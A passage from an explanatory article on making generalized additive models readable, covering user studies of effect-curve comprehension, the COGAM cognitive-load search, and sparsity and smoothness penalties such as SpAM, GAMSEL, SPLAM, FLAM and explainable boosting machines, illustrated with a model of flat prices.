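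Ratings of effort also don't measure understanding. People may read a tiring curve correctly or miss something important in an easy one. The researchers do report a preliminary analysis in which more participants misread values from plots with higher complexity scores under the formula, which suggests that the ratings reflect real difficulty.

Shah and Hoeffner (2002), in *Review of Graph Comprehension Research*, name three influences on how people read a graph: its visual features, the reader's knowledge of graphs, and the reader's expectations about the content. The experiment with 144 plots varied only the visual features. The test at the start removed 26 of the 83 recruits, so the results describe people who are good at reading graphs. Other readers may have more trouble. In *Measuring Real World Understanding of Patterns in Data Graphics*, people's ability to interpret charts varied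 with their age and education. Peebles and Ali report that in their earlier experiments with two-line graphs, people without expertise often ignored or could not interpret the variable on the horizontal axis.

Removing the feature names took away people's expectations about the curves. This made the comparison between shapes fair, but a bank's analyst who sees a dip in the effect of income will ask why it is there, and a dip with an obvious explanation may take little effort to understand. Participants also saw each curve on its own. Someone using the twelve-feature model of flat prices has to read twelve curves, and the formula gives no way to combine their scores.

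### Staircases and waves

All this evidence concerns reversals more than smoothness. The age effects from the flat example show how far apart the two can be:

| Age effect | Smooth | Turning points in the first 20 years | Predicted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 3 a year | yes | 0 | 1.72 |
| Drops by 15 every fifth year and is flat in between | no | 0 | 1.72 |
| Has the five-year ripple | yes, mathematically | 8 | 4.75 |

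The staircase has jumps but never changes direction, so the formula gives it the same score as the straight line. The ripple gets a much higher score, even though it has no jumps.

A staircase may even be easier to use for simulation, because every age from 10 to 14 years has an effect of −30 and the reader can't misjudge a position on a slope. Counterfactual questions are harder, because the reader has to know where each step is. Another year usually changes nothing, but going from 9 to 10 years lowers a flat's price by 15.

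Two of the five measures, graph length and polynomial degree, penalise jumps. On a square plot with sides of length 1, a straight line between opposite corners has a length of 1.41, while a staircase between them has a length of 2 if the plot includes the vertical parts. A polynomial needs a high degree to follow steps closely. Both measures explained less of the variance in ratings than turning points did, which suggests that jumps added less to people's effort than reversals. This evidence is weak because the measures differ in other ways and are strongly correlated. In curves from real models, jumps and reversals probably often occur together, since a model that follows random noise in small steps will go down nearly as often as up. A clearer test would compare a staircase with a ramp of the same height.

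Smoothness can also matter when a curve has no reversals. The ripple in the age curve creates reversals only if it swings by more than about 2.4 either way, because a smaller ripple is never steep enough to outweigh the fall of 3 a year. If it swung by only 2, the curve would fall throughout the first 20 years, at a rate that varied between about 0.5 and 5.5 a year. It would have no turning points there and would get the lowest possible score. But a reader who wanted to know how another year changes the price would still have to find the right place on the curve.

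The opposite problem appears after 20 years, when the plain curve is level. Any ripple there produces turning points, even one that swings by 0.1, which is too small to notice on the graph. That small ripple would have eight turning points between 20 and 40 years, as many as the large ripple has in the first 20 years. Anyone who counts turning points therefore has to decide how small a ripple to ignore.

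A curvature penalty, by contrast, grows with the size of a ripple, so a very small ripple adds little to it, which is closer to what a person sees. But it also penalizes a single sharp bend that a reader understands at a glance, such as the corner at 20 years. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, accept that curvature may be good at detecting overfitting, which is when a model follows random noise in its data, but say that it "does not directly relate to how the model is understood".

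### When a plot is not enough

People who argue for additive models usually assume that people can understand any function of one feature once they see its graph. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar build this assumption into their method, which combines one-feature curves through addition, multiplication and other operations. Their first rule for a transparent model is that any function of a single variable counts as transparent, because a person can plot it and picture how it behaves.

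Their best example, stretching a piece of aluminium, supports the rule because a plot is clearly a better explanation than a formula. The graph of the force the metal resists first rises in a straight line, then bends, and eventually falls until the metal breaks. That shape is easy to describe, but a short formula for it is hard to find. For aluminium at 300°C, a search produced a four-term formula that explained 16% of the variance. The formula that explained 97% had 18 terms, including one cosine inside another.

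In an appendix, however, they write that the assumption is sometimes too strong, and that many papers on additive models rely on it without saying so while producing very complicated curves. Several of their own training choices favour simple curves, and they mention splines as a way to enforce simplicity. Their suggested definition of simplicity includes smoothness and the number of inflection points, where a curve starts bending the other way. Counting inflection points would detect the small ripple that never reverses.

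People can miss important relationships in even very simple graphs. In *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri asked people to explore graphs of only four values, arranged two by two, and half of the participants missed surprising relationships in the data. These graphs showed how two variables combine, so they are not effect curves. But if people can miss what matters in four values, they may also miss it in a curve.

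Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also describe a test of understanding in which a person must find the range of outputs for a given range of inputs. Turning points make this harder. If a curve only rises or only falls, the reader needs to look at just the two ends of the range. For flats between 10 and 15 years old, the plain age effect runs from −30 to −45. The rippled effect has the same values at 10 and 15 years, but in between it rises to −27.3 and falls to −47.7. To find its range, the reader has to locate both turning points and compare them with the ends.

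## Is one curve easier to understand than several straight lines?

A model can sometimes use fewer features if their effects can bend. In the model of flat prices, the age effect falls by 3 a year for 20 years and then stays at −60. A straight line can't match both parts, because one that keeps falling by 3 a year takes 150 off the price of a fifty-year-old flat instead of 60, and a gentler one takes too little off a flat that is ten or twenty years old. A modeller who wants only straight lines can recover some accuracy by adding features that tend to go with age, such as the energy rating, the state of the kitchen and the condition of the lift, but the reader then has to learn four straight lines instead of one bent one.

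*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) was an early direct attempt to find out which kind of model readers handle better. It compared a full additive model, which has a line graph for every feature, with a sparse linear model, which keeps only some features and shows each one's weight as a bar. The paper's own method, Cognitive-GAM (COGAM), combines the two by keeping some curves, turning other features into bars and dropping the rest.

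### The price of a curve

Comparing a curve with a bar takes a common unit. Abdul and colleagues use the visual chunk, the stretch of a line between two reversals, and add up a weighted total:

load = chunks in all curves + α × number of straight-line graphs + β × number of bars

Features that the model leaves out count as nothing.

To find α and β, the researchers timed people as they studied a chart of house-price effects, after warning them that the chart would disappear before the questions. They made 27 charts, with four, eight or twelve features and different mixtures of curves, straight-line graphs and bars. Of the 1,318 people who attempted the survey, only 305 passed the chart-reading test used for screening, leaving about 11 people per chart.

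The researchers then fitted a formula for the logarithm of reading time. Each chunk added 0.039, each straight-line graph 0.071 and each bar 0.048. If the logarithm is natural, a straight-line graph lengthened reading time by about 7%, a bar by about 5%, and the average curve in the experiment, which had 3.4 chunks, by about 14%.

Dividing by the figure for a chunk gives α = 0.071 / 0.039 = 1.82, close to the 1.83 in the paper. The same division gives β = 0.048 / 0.039 = 1.23, but the paper has 0.686, which is roughly the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph. The slip makes bars look much cheaper than they were:

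| One average curve adds as much load as | With the printed weights | With β recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line graphs | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Bars | 5.0 | 2.8 |

The choice of weight can change whether a curve has a lower load than several bars. Four bars have a load of 2.7 with the printed weight and 4.9 with the recalculated one, compared with 3.4 for an average curve. On the recalculated figures, a typical curve saves effort once it replaces three bars or two straight-line graphs.

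This conversion rate holds only for average curves. In the first version of the fit, which counted curves and chunks separately, each curve added 0.385 but each of its chunks subtracted 0.073. Taken literally, adding a curve with six chunks would make a chart quicker to read. This is probably because the number of chunks rose almost in step with the number of curves, so the fit couldn't separate their effects. The researchers later merged the two counts. The experiment therefore shows roughly how much a whole curve adds to reading time, but it doesn't show that extra reversals slow readers down.

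Oddly, the merged formula gives a curve that never reverses a load of 1, lower than the 1.83 it gives a straight line. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people take in several chunks of a curve at once. The ratings in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* are consistent with this, since each further turning point added less effort than the one before. A sum that counts every chunk equally probably overstates the load of very wiggly curves.

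### Choosing which features to bend

Once every chart has a load, the next step is to find models that are accurate for their load. Each feature can have a curve, have a straight line or be left out, so twelve features allow 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Trying them all would take too long, so the COGAM search uses two rankings instead.

The first ranking is by mutual information, which measures how much a feature on its own reveals about the outcome. The search drops the features with the lowest scores first. It then ranks the remaining features by R², the share of variation in the outcome that a straight line through that feature explains, and makes the features with the highest R² linear first. Whatever is left gets a smooth curve. Once both rankings are fixed, only the number of features to drop and the number to straighten remain open, which leaves 90 models with at least one feature.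 (Earlier methods such as GAMSEL and SPLAM also drop and straighten features, but they don't count the reader's effort.)

The rankings are quick but crude. Two features that carry the same information can both score highly, although the model needs only one. A low R² can mean that an effect is curved or that it is straight but weak, so the search may use a curve for a feature that is barely worth including even as a straight line.

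A more serious problem is that the remaining curves tend to get wigglier as other features lose their curves or drop out. Suppose that many of the 11- to 13-year-old flats in the data are near a new metro station. Distance to the station accounts for their higher prices while it is in the model. If the search drops that feature, the model can fit these flats better only by bending another curve, and the age curve may gain a bump between 11 and 13 years. The model then has one feature fewer, but its age curve has two more turning points and suggests that flats become more attractive at age 11.

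Abdul and colleagues treat this as overfitting, which they counter through the curvature penalty. The fitting procedure minimises

squared error + λ × total curvature of the effect curves

where a larger λ gives smoother curves. Normally the search would try a range of values for λ and keep the best. As features disappear, however, a small λ becomes more tempting, because wigglier curves can make up for some of the lost accuracy. The COGAM search therefore raises the lowest value it will try as it goes along, based on the λ it chose at the previous step.

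This should remove many wiggles that follow random noise, but the bump in the metro example isn't noise. In that city, 11-year-old flats cost more than their age alone would suggest, so the bump would also improve predictions for flats the model has not seen. A heavy penalty would flatten the bump and make predictions somewhat less accurate, while a light one would leave a curve that predicts well but misleads anyone who reads it as the effect of age.

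### Four datasets

The researchers ran the search on datasets of Boston house prices, Ames house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, and measured accuracy on data not used for training. In general, models with more chunks were more accurate. But on the Boston data and one other dataset, some mixed models were about as accurate as the full additive model and had about as low a load as the sparse linear model. On another dataset, every reduction in load reduced accuracy somewhat.

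The Ames data gave the clearest case of curves replacing straight lines. The sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full additive model there, which suggests that most of the effects were close to straight. But some mixed models matched its accuracy with a lower load. In the charts, the researchers found that a smaller number of curves had replaced several linear features.

### Reading, remembering and calculating

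For the main experiment, Abdul and colleagues picked a Boston model that was as accurate as the full additive model and had the low cognitive load of the sparse linear one. This was the best case for their method, and not every dataset offers such a model. They compared it with the other two models, showing each participant only one of the three.

Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, 398 passed the screening. The three groups in the paper have 130, 131 and 120 members, a total of 381, which leaves 17 people unaccounted for. Those 17 are unlikely to change the results for recall and counterfactual questions, where p was below 0.0001. The result for reading time is less secure, because its p-value of 0.0043 was only just below the researchers' threshold of 0.005.

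Participants studied the chart until they felt ready and then reproduced it from memory, drawing the curves on empty axes and setting the weights of linear features with sliders. The researchers turned each drawing into a model and compared its predictions with those of the original. Later, participants answered counterfactual questions about the price with the chart visible again.

| | Sparse linear model | Mixed model | Full additive model |
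|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | shorter | shorter | longest |
| Recall from memory | better | better | worst |
| Errors on counterfactual questions, chart in view | largest | in between | smallest |

One participant remembered some curves in the full model as not "much different from random noise". The three groups did not differ significantly in the mental effort they reported or in matching features to their charts, which was easy for everyone.

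The paper gives conflicting accounts of which model people found easiest to understand. In the statistical test, the sparse linear and mixed models rank equally, and both rank above the full additive model. But the summary of the same experiment describes the sparse linear model as the "least easy to understand". It is safer to draw no conclusion from these ratings.

The shape of the effects may not be the only cause of the clear counterfactual result. Suppose someone asks how the price changes if a flat has 75 m² instead of 60. With a graph, the reader looks up two heights and subtracts. With a bar, the reader has to find the weight, work out the difference in area and multiply (4 × 15 = 60). Some participants complained about this arithmetic, and others found negative weights confusing. A straight-line graph would have spared them the multiplication, but none of the three groups saw a linear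 effect in that form. The sparse linear model's poor score may therefore be due to the bar chart. According to the timing experiment, a straight-line graph takes only about 2% longer to read than a bar, which seems worthwhile if people will need to answer such questions.

The counterfactual result is also easy to miss. NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI* (2020), a plain-language account from the researchers' own university, reports that people read the mixed model faster and remembered it better than the full additive model. It mentions that the researchers also tested how well people could apply their understanding to new cases, but omits that people did worse on those counterfactual questions with the mixed model.

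### Later comparisons

The later studies closest to this question test only parts of it. Bo and colleagues compared one linear formula for house prices with formulas that change at a living area of 2,500 square feet. In one version, participants learned a basic formula and then only what changes for larger houses. For instance, an extra square foot is worth $95 in a smaller house and $120 more than that in a larger one. All the formulas used the same four features, so the study shows how a bend affects understanding when sparsity stays the same.

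The bend added very little time. The 160 participants predicted the house prices that a more complicated model, a random forest, would give. Those who had learned the single formula or the basic formula with its changes took about 47 seconds per house. Those who had learned two separate formulas, or had seen a new formula for each house, took about 56 seconds. When predicting from memory, the single-formula group was off by $270,100 on average, and the other three groups by $172,600.

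Part of that gap arises because a single formula describes the random forest less well. But people with a two-part formula were also better at predicting what their own formula would give. Their average error was $134,200, compared with $231,600 for people with a single formula or one per house. A bend can evidently be easy to remember if people learn it as one exception to a simple rule. However, the participants saw numbers in a table, and the weights of other features could change at the same point, so the study did not test effect curves.

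A few extra straight lines may not make a model much harder to understand. Rawshan and colleagues gave some participants three weights and others six, and the difference had no significant effect on accuracy. Their groups could be as small as 20 people, so they may have missed a modest effect. People may still dislike the extra length. In a survey for *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), 57 students rated how easy several models were to understand. They rated a linear model with 14 features lower than a model with six separate effects and a small unexplained part that supplied 10% of the prediction. The differences were small, and the students didn't have to use the models.

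Readers with relevant training can interpret plotted curves. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, twelve clinicians judged statements about eight risk curves as true or false. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and usually felt certain that they understood the curves. The study did not include a linear model for comparison.

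Abdul and colleagues suggest simple explanations for low-stakes uses such as song recommendations and more detailed ones for doctors, but their results support choosing by what readers have to do and whether they will have the chart in front of them. An estate agent who quotes prices during viewings has to remember the model, so a few straight-line effects work best, perhaps with one bend that is easy to describe. A valuer at a desk who has to estimate how another ten years will affect a flat's price is better off with the age curve, even if it takes longer to read.

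## How is a model made sparse and smooth?

The COGAM search decides which features get a curve, but like many other methods it leaves the shape of each curve to a curvature penalty. For a single feature, these methods look for the curve f that minimises

squared error + λ × ∫ f″(x)² dx

The second derivative, f″, is the rate at which the slope changes. It is zero along a straight line, however steep, and large where the curve bends sharply. Squaring it makes upward and downward bends count equally, and the integral adds up the squared values over the range of the feature.

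A sine wave shows how fast the penalty grows. The wave sin(2πmx) completes m cycles as x goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating it twice multiplies it by −(2πm)², so its squared second derivative is (2πm)⁴ × sin²(2πmx). Over whole cycles, sin² averages one half, which gives

∫ f″(x)² dx = (2πm)⁴ / 2

The penalty is about 779 for a wave with one cycle, 12,468 for two cycles and 199,494 for four. Doubling the number of cycles multiplies the penalty by 16, while doubling the height of the wave multiplies it by only 4.

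In the flat model, the ripple that moves the age effect up and down by 6 has a penalty of about 898 over the first 20 years, with age in years and prices in thousands. A ripple of 2 would have a penalty of 100, even though it creates no turning points in those years, and a ripple of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.25.

The corner at 20 years, where the slope changes by 3, adds little to the penalty if the curve can round it off. A bend spread evenly over w years has a penalty of 9/w, which is 1.8 for five years, 9 for one year, and infinite only for a perfectly sharp corner. A λ large enough to flatten a noisy ripple can therefore leave the bend easy to recognise.

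These figures depend on the units. If age is measured in months, the same ripple has a penalty 1,728 times smaller, so a modeller has to put the features on a common scale or choose a separate λ for each curve.

### How much smoothing is enough?

With λ = 0, the curve passes through every data point, noise included, provided no two cases share a value of the feature. As λ grows without limit, the curve approaches the best-fitting straight line. For values of λ in between, the best curve is a cubic spline whose pieces join at the data points.

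*Generalized Additive Model Selection* (Chouldechova and Hastie, 2015) explains the effect of λ by splitting the curve into a constant, a straight line and a series of increasingly wiggly components. The penalty does not change the constant or the line. It multiplies every other component by 1 / (1 + λd), where d grows with the component's curvature.

As a simplified example, suppose the wiggly components are waves, one for each number of cycles, with d = 1 for the slowest. Doubling the number of cycles multiplies the curvature by 16, so d is the fourth power of the number of cycles.

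| Component | d | Share kept, λ = 0.0001 | Share kept, λ = 0.01 | Share kept, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight line | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 cycle | 1 | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| 2 cycles | 16 | 100% | 86% | 6% |
| 4 cycles | 256 | 98% | 28% | 0.4% |
| 8 cycles | 4,096 | 71% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Effective degrees of freedom | | 12.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of all the shares, including those of waves that the table leaves out. This sum is roughly equivalent to the number of freely chosen numbers in the curve. A straight line has 2, and a curve through all n data points has n. Dividing λ by 100 lets in waves that are only about three times as fast as before, so software usually tries values of λ that differ by a constant factor, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

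To choose between these values, a modeller can use cross-validation. This means splitting the data into, say, ten parts, fitting the curve to nine of them with each λ, measuring the error on the tenth, and repeating this until every part has served as the test. Generalized cross-validation replaces the repeated fitting with a formula:

mean squared error / (1 − effective degrees of freedom / n)²

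With 100 flats, the divisor is 0.90 for a curve with 5 effective degrees of freedom and 0.64 for one with 20. The more flexible curve is chosen only if its squared error is more than 29% lower.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead treats the curve's departures from a straight line as random, with a typical size that depends on λ, and picks the λ that makes the observed data most probable. In practice, REML is less likely than generalized cross-validation to choose a badly undersmoothed curve.

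All three criteria select for good predictions or a good statistical fit, and none measures how hard the curve is to read. A modeller who cares about readers can favour smoother curves. On a dataset of emails, for instance, Chouldechova and Hastie use the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest model whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest.

### Removing a feature

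The curvature penalty cannot remove a feature from the model, because even an infinite λ leaves a straight line. Removing a feature requires a penalty on the size of its whole effect. *Sparse Additive Models* (Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues, 2007) defines size as the root mean square of a curve's values across the data. For example, an effect that adds 2 to the price of half the flats and subtracts 2 from the rest has a size of 2.

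Their method, SpAM, starts with every curve at zero and goes through the features in turn:

1. Subtract all the other curves from the outcome, which leaves the part that this feature still has to explain.
2. Smooth this remainder against the feature to get a candidate curve. Any standard smoother will do.
3. Multiply the candidate by max(0, 1 − λ/size).
4. Shift the result so that its average is zero, and go on to the next feature.

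The cycle repeats until the curves stop changing. The λ here is the price of size, and is separate from the λ for curvature.

Suppose three candidate curves have sizes 5, 2 and 0.6, and λ = 1. The multipliers are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the fitted effects have sizes 4, 1 and 0. The table compares these sizes with the results of two other penalties at the same λ. For all three penalties, the fitted size minimises half the squared distance from the candidate size plus the penalty.

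| Size of candidate curve | Penalty on half the squared size | Penalty on size (SpAM) | Fixed charge for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the squared size of each effect shrinks every effect but removes none, because shrinking a small effect all the way to zero barely reduces the penalty. SpAM's penalty is proportional to the size itself, so it keeps falling at the same rate down to zero, and an effect is removed if it doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty.

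SpAM's penalty halves the weak effect that survives it but shrinks the strong one by only a fifth. This can mislead a reader. If the weak effect comes from the storey, and the data suggest that a top-floor flat is worth 3 more than average, the model will show 1.5. The penalty also distorts comparisons between features, making the strong effect 4 times the size of the weak one instead of 2.5 times.

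One remedy is to use the penalty only to select features, then fit the model again with the survivors and no penalty on size. Another is to charge for each feature directly, as in the last column of the table. Statisticians call this an L0 penalty. Hazimeh, Mazumder and Radchenko (2021), in *Grouped Variable Selection with Discrete Optimization*, apply it to additive models by minimising

squared error + λ₀ × number of features + λ × total curvature

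λ₀ controls the number of features, and λ controls the smoothness of their curves. According to Hazimeh and colleagues, penalties on size tend to keep whole groups of correlated features, such as a flat's area and its numbers of rooms and bathrooms, whereas penalising the number of features directly favours a smaller set.

Finding the best set of features can take a lot of computation, because thirty features have more than a billion possible subsets and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Hazimeh and colleagues offer a fast search that improves one curve at a time and then tries small changes to the set of features. Their slower search proves that its answer is the best possible by ruling out large families of subsets at once. It solved problems with 5 million features and 1,000 cases in minutes to hours.

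Shrinkage can help when data are noisy, because an effect that looks strong is often partly luck, and reducing it improves predictions. For such cases, Hazimeh and colleagues allow an extra penalty on squared weights in their linear models.

With any of these penalties, the number of features the model keeps depends heavily on λ. Ravikumar and colleagues trained a spam filter on 300 emails with 57 features. The filter kept two features at λ = 0.0055 and all 57 at λ = 0.0035. They suggest choosing λ by generalized cross-validation or a similar formula, but they call these formulas heuristics and expect the resulting models to keep too many features.

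Their test on Boston house prices went better. They took ten real features and added 20 useless ones, half random numbers and half shuffled copies of the real features. SpAM kept six features, all real. The four most important were the number of rooms, the share of lower-status residents, the pupil–teacher ratio and the crime rate. Chouldechova and Hastie ran their own method on a similar mix of real and useless features, and the same four were among the first to enter the model.

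### Joining the two penalties

SpAM leaves smoothness to whichever smoother the modeller picks for the second step. Meier, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2008), in *High-dimensional additive modeling*, put both goals into one penalty for each curve:

λ₁ × √(size² + λ₂ × curvature)

where curvature is again the integral of the squared second derivative. With λ₁ = 1, a straight-line effect of size 3 costs 3. A wiggly effect of the same size costs √(9 + 16) = 5 if λ₂ times its curvature is 16. Because the square root covers both parts, the penalty can still push a whole curve to exactly zero.

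They tested it on simulated data with 150 cases and 200 features, of which only four had any effect. When they set λ₂ to zero in an example run, the curves were clearly wigglier than the true ones. With both parts in place, the method found all four in each of 100 runs, but it also kept an average of about 24 features with no effect.

Those extra features remain partly because λ₁ controls both which features are selected and how much their effects are shrunk. A value high enough to exclude every useless feature would also shrink the real effects, so a λ₁ chosen for good predictions tends to be too low for good selection. The adaptive version of the method avoids much of this problem by fitting the model twice, with a smaller penalty in the second fit for effects that looked strong in the first. It kept only about four useless features and still found all four real ones.

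However, if a feature's effect really does wiggle, a modeller who assumes too much smoothness under a joint penalty may lose the whole feature as well as the detail of its curve. In another simulation, Meier and colleagues used 80 features, again with four real effects, and the ordinary method found all four every time. When two of the effects oscillated several times faster, it found 2.8 on average, and the adaptive version found 2.3. Fast waves are hard to detect in 100 cases with any method, though, and the boosting method they used for comparison found only 2.2.

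Haris, Simon and Shojaie (2022) prove in *Generalized Sparse Additive Models* that adding the ordinary curvature penalty to SpAM's penalty on size fails when the curves are flexible enough to fit any data. If the fit drops even one feature, all the remaining effects must be straight lines.

This happens because the usual penalty squares the curvature. If a wiggly curve shrinks to a hundredth of its height, its squared curvature falls to a ten-thousandth, so a tiny curve adds almost nothing to the smoothness penalty even if it is wiggly. Only the penalty on size can keep it out of the model, and that penalty has the same weight for every feature. Whether a feature gets in therefore depends on how large the remaining errors are, not on whether the feature is related to them.

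Taking the square root of the integral solves this, because the penalty then shrinks in step with the curve. (A fixed charge for each feature also solves it, since a tiny curve pays as much as a large one.) Haris and colleagues therefore use

λ × size + λ² × √(curvature)

for each curve. Their theory shows that tying the two weights together like this gives the best possible rate of improvement as the data grow, up to a constant factor. If λ is 0.1, the weight on smoothness is 0.01, and halving the first divides the second by four. A modeller who would have tried 30 values of each weight now has 30 models to compare instead of 900.

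In their experiments, models with one setting for both weights usually predicted about as well as models with two. But linking them suits prediction better than readability, because someone who wants many features and very smooth curves, or few features and detailed curves, needs to set the two weights separately.

### Choosing between a line and a curve

Many effects are close to straight, and fitting a curve to each of them makes the model harder to read for no benefit. *Sparse Partially Linear Additive Models* (Lou, Bien and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a model with 300 relevant features, of which only five have curved effects. SpAM would fit 300 curves, and someone would have to inspect them all to find the five curved effects.

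Chouldechova and Hastie's method, GAMSEL, chooses between no effect, a straight line and a flexible curve for each feature while it fits the model, whereas COGAM ranks the features in advance. GAMSEL's penalty per unit of size is weighted by γ for the line and 1 − γ for the curve, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1, so a low γ favours lines. As the overall penalty strength λ falls, a feature typically goes from no effect to a line and then to a curve.

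Chouldechova and Hastie simulated 200 cases with six straight effects, four curved ones and 20 useless features. Changing γ from 0.4 to 0.6 made little difference to how well GAMSEL separated real features from useless ones. But at 0.6, GAMSEL fitted every effect it kept as a curve, because only a curve can fit both straight and curved effects. They advise against setting γ above 0.5.

SPLAM, the method of Lou, Bien and colleagues, penalizes each curve once for being in the model and again for its bends. With equal weights on the two penalties, a straight effect of size 5 has a total penalty of ½ × 5 = 2.5. A curve of the same size whose bends have size 4 has a total penalty of ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5. Without the second penalty, SPLAM becomes SpAM. Neither method has a curvature penalty in this form, so smoothness comes from building each curve from a small number of spline pieces.

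In a simulation with three curved effects, seven straight ones and 90 useless features, SPLAM sorted all the curved and straight effects correctly. On real data, the results varied with the subject:

| Dataset | Features available | SPLAM: features kept | SPLAM: of these, curves | SpAM: features kept | SpAM: of these, curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 57 | 41 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 733 | 10 | 1,461 | 1,364 |
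| News articles | 47,236 | 5,293 | 4 | 4,683 | 4,498 |
| Photo matching | 10,000 | 1,853 | 27 | 2,770 | 2,770 |

On the news articles, SPLAM kept more features than SpAM but fitted curves to only four of them, and it made fewer errors. A person could study those four curves and sort the other 5,289 features by weight, although nobody could keep the whole model in mind. On the spam emails, allowing lines as well as curves simplified the model very little, because nearly every effect was curved.

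Later methods make the same three-way choice with Bayesian statistics. In simulations for *Bayesian Generalized Additive Model Selection Including a Fast Variational Option* (2022), the new method classified effects as zero, straight or curved more accurately than GAMSEL. *Bayesian Effect Selection in Additive Models with an Application to Time-to-Event Data* (2024) raises the question of what exactly the straight part of a curved effect is, which the earlier methods mostly do not address.

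The slope of the best straight line through a curved effect can depend on which cases are in the data. If the flats are evenly spread between 0 and 40 years old, the best line through the plain age effect falls by 1.5 a year. If no flat is older than 20, it falls by 3. Reporting the age effect as "−1.5 a year plus a correction" would be mathematically correct, but no flat in the model loses 1.5 a year. When the method selects a curve over a line, it is clearer to show readers the whole curve.

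### Methods that allow jumps

Some effects jump, for example where a purchase tax starts at a certain price or a discount ends at a certain age. A curvature penalty handles these jumps badly. A drop of 15 within one year, with level stretches on both sides, has a penalty of at least 2,700, three times the penalty for the whole 20-year ripple. The fitted curve will therefore spread the drop over several years or bend in the wrong direction on either side of it.

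*Fused Lasso Additive Model* (Petersen, Witten and Simon, 2014) penalises changes in a feature's effect instead of its curvature. The method, FLAM, sorts the cases by the feature and penalises the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values of the effect. Many of these differences become exactly zero, which leaves a small number of flat steps. The data determine where the steps begin and end. A second penalty, on the size of the whole effect, removes features by using the same kind of multiplier as SpAM.

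The two kinds of penalty rank the age effects of the flat model very differently:

| Age effect over the first 20 years | Curvature penalty | Total movement up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 3 a year | 0 | 60 |
| Drops by 15 every fifth year | infinite | 60 |
| Has the five-year ripple | 898 | 104 |

Total movement is the same for the slope and the staircase, and only reversals add to it. This is close to how people rated the 144 plots. But FLAM always returns steps, even when the true effect is a smooth slope.

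FLAM can also be detailed in one part of a feature's range and flat in another, whereas a single λ for curvature penalizes it equally everywhere. FLAM's complexity is easy to state. Petersen and colleagues show that, without the second penalty, its degrees of freedom are normally one more than the total number of jumps across all the effects.

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) also produce stepped curves, but build them from many small corrections. Lou and colleagues described the basic procedure in their 2012 comparison of additive models. All the curves start at zero. The procedure takes the first feature, calculates the model's current errors, and trains a small decision tree to predict them from that feature alone. A tree with two leaves makes a single cut. It might, for example, add 4 to the predicted price of flats under 12 years old and subtract 4 from the rest. The procedure adds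 this step to the age curve, moves on to the next feature, and returns to the first after the last.

Lou and colleagues replaced each single tree with the average of 100 trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The trees cut at slightly different ages, so the average has many small steps where one tree would have a large one. To decide how many rounds to run, they set aside a fifth of the training data and noted when the error on it leveled off. They did this five times, with a different fifth each time, then retrained on all the data for the average number of rounds. EBM software also scales down each new tree, so no single correction has much influence.

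This procedure does not penalize bends, reversals or the number of features. Small trees, averaging and early stopping limit how closely the curves follow noise, but every round includes each feature, so nearly every feature ends up with a curve. An EBM is therefore not sparse unless the modeller prunes it, for instance by using the finished curves as inputs to a lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the size of its weights.

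*Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Takagi, 2026) describes a method that builds pruning into a stepped model. Random trees cut each feature's range into many overlapping intervals without using the outcome. Each interval gets a weight, and the effect of a flat's age, for example, is the sum of the weights of the intervals that contain that age. A penalty on each feature's weights as a group sets them all to zero if the feature contributes too little. Choosing the intervals at random saves time because only the weights have to be learned.

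Kanamori and colleagues designed the method, called SARTRE, to find out which variables in a dataset directly influence which others. This requires fitting a separate additive model for every variable, and the usual approach also runs a statistical test on every effect. SARTRE needs no tests and was much faster, with similar or better accuracy. But it has no term that limits the number of steps or reversals, so the features it quickly selects may have curves that are hard to read.

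### Neural versions

A small neural network can also produce an effect curve. GAMI-Net, one of the models that Sudjianto and Zhang review, has one such network for each feature and one for each interaction between two features. It adds three constraints to ordinary training, including sparsity and heredity. Sparsity limits the number of separate effects and interactions. Heredity allows an interaction, such as one between age and area, only if the model already contains the separate effect of at least one of the two features.

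The third constraint, marginal clarity, prevents interactions from including part of the separate effects. Otherwise, some of the age effect could be moved into the interaction between age and area without changing any price, and the age curve would no longer show the full average effect of age.

Smoothness is not one of the three, so it depends on how the networks are built. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below some threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Their curves consist of straight pieces joined at corners. For the flat model this would be ideal, because one such unit and a straight line reproduce the plain age effect exactly:

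age effect = −3 × age + 3 × max(0, age − 20)

A larger network can have hundreds of corners, and nothing in the three constraints makes it use only one.

ExNN, an earlier design from the same group, does have a smoothness constraint, but it applies its curves to weighted combinations of features, such as area plus 20 times the number of bathrooms. A sparsity constraint limits the number of combinations and the number of features in each, and an orthogonality constraint keeps the combinations from overlapping. Sudjianto and Zhang report that ExNN balances accuracy and interpretability well. A reader still has to calculate each combination before looking up its effect, and if bathrooms appear in several combinations, no single curve shows the effect of adding one.

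### Which method suits which data?

With a dozen features and a few thousand cases, as in the flat example, ordinary splines with a curvature penalty and REML are a good start. With only twelve curves to look at, someone who knows the market can remove the weak ones by hand and fit the model again.

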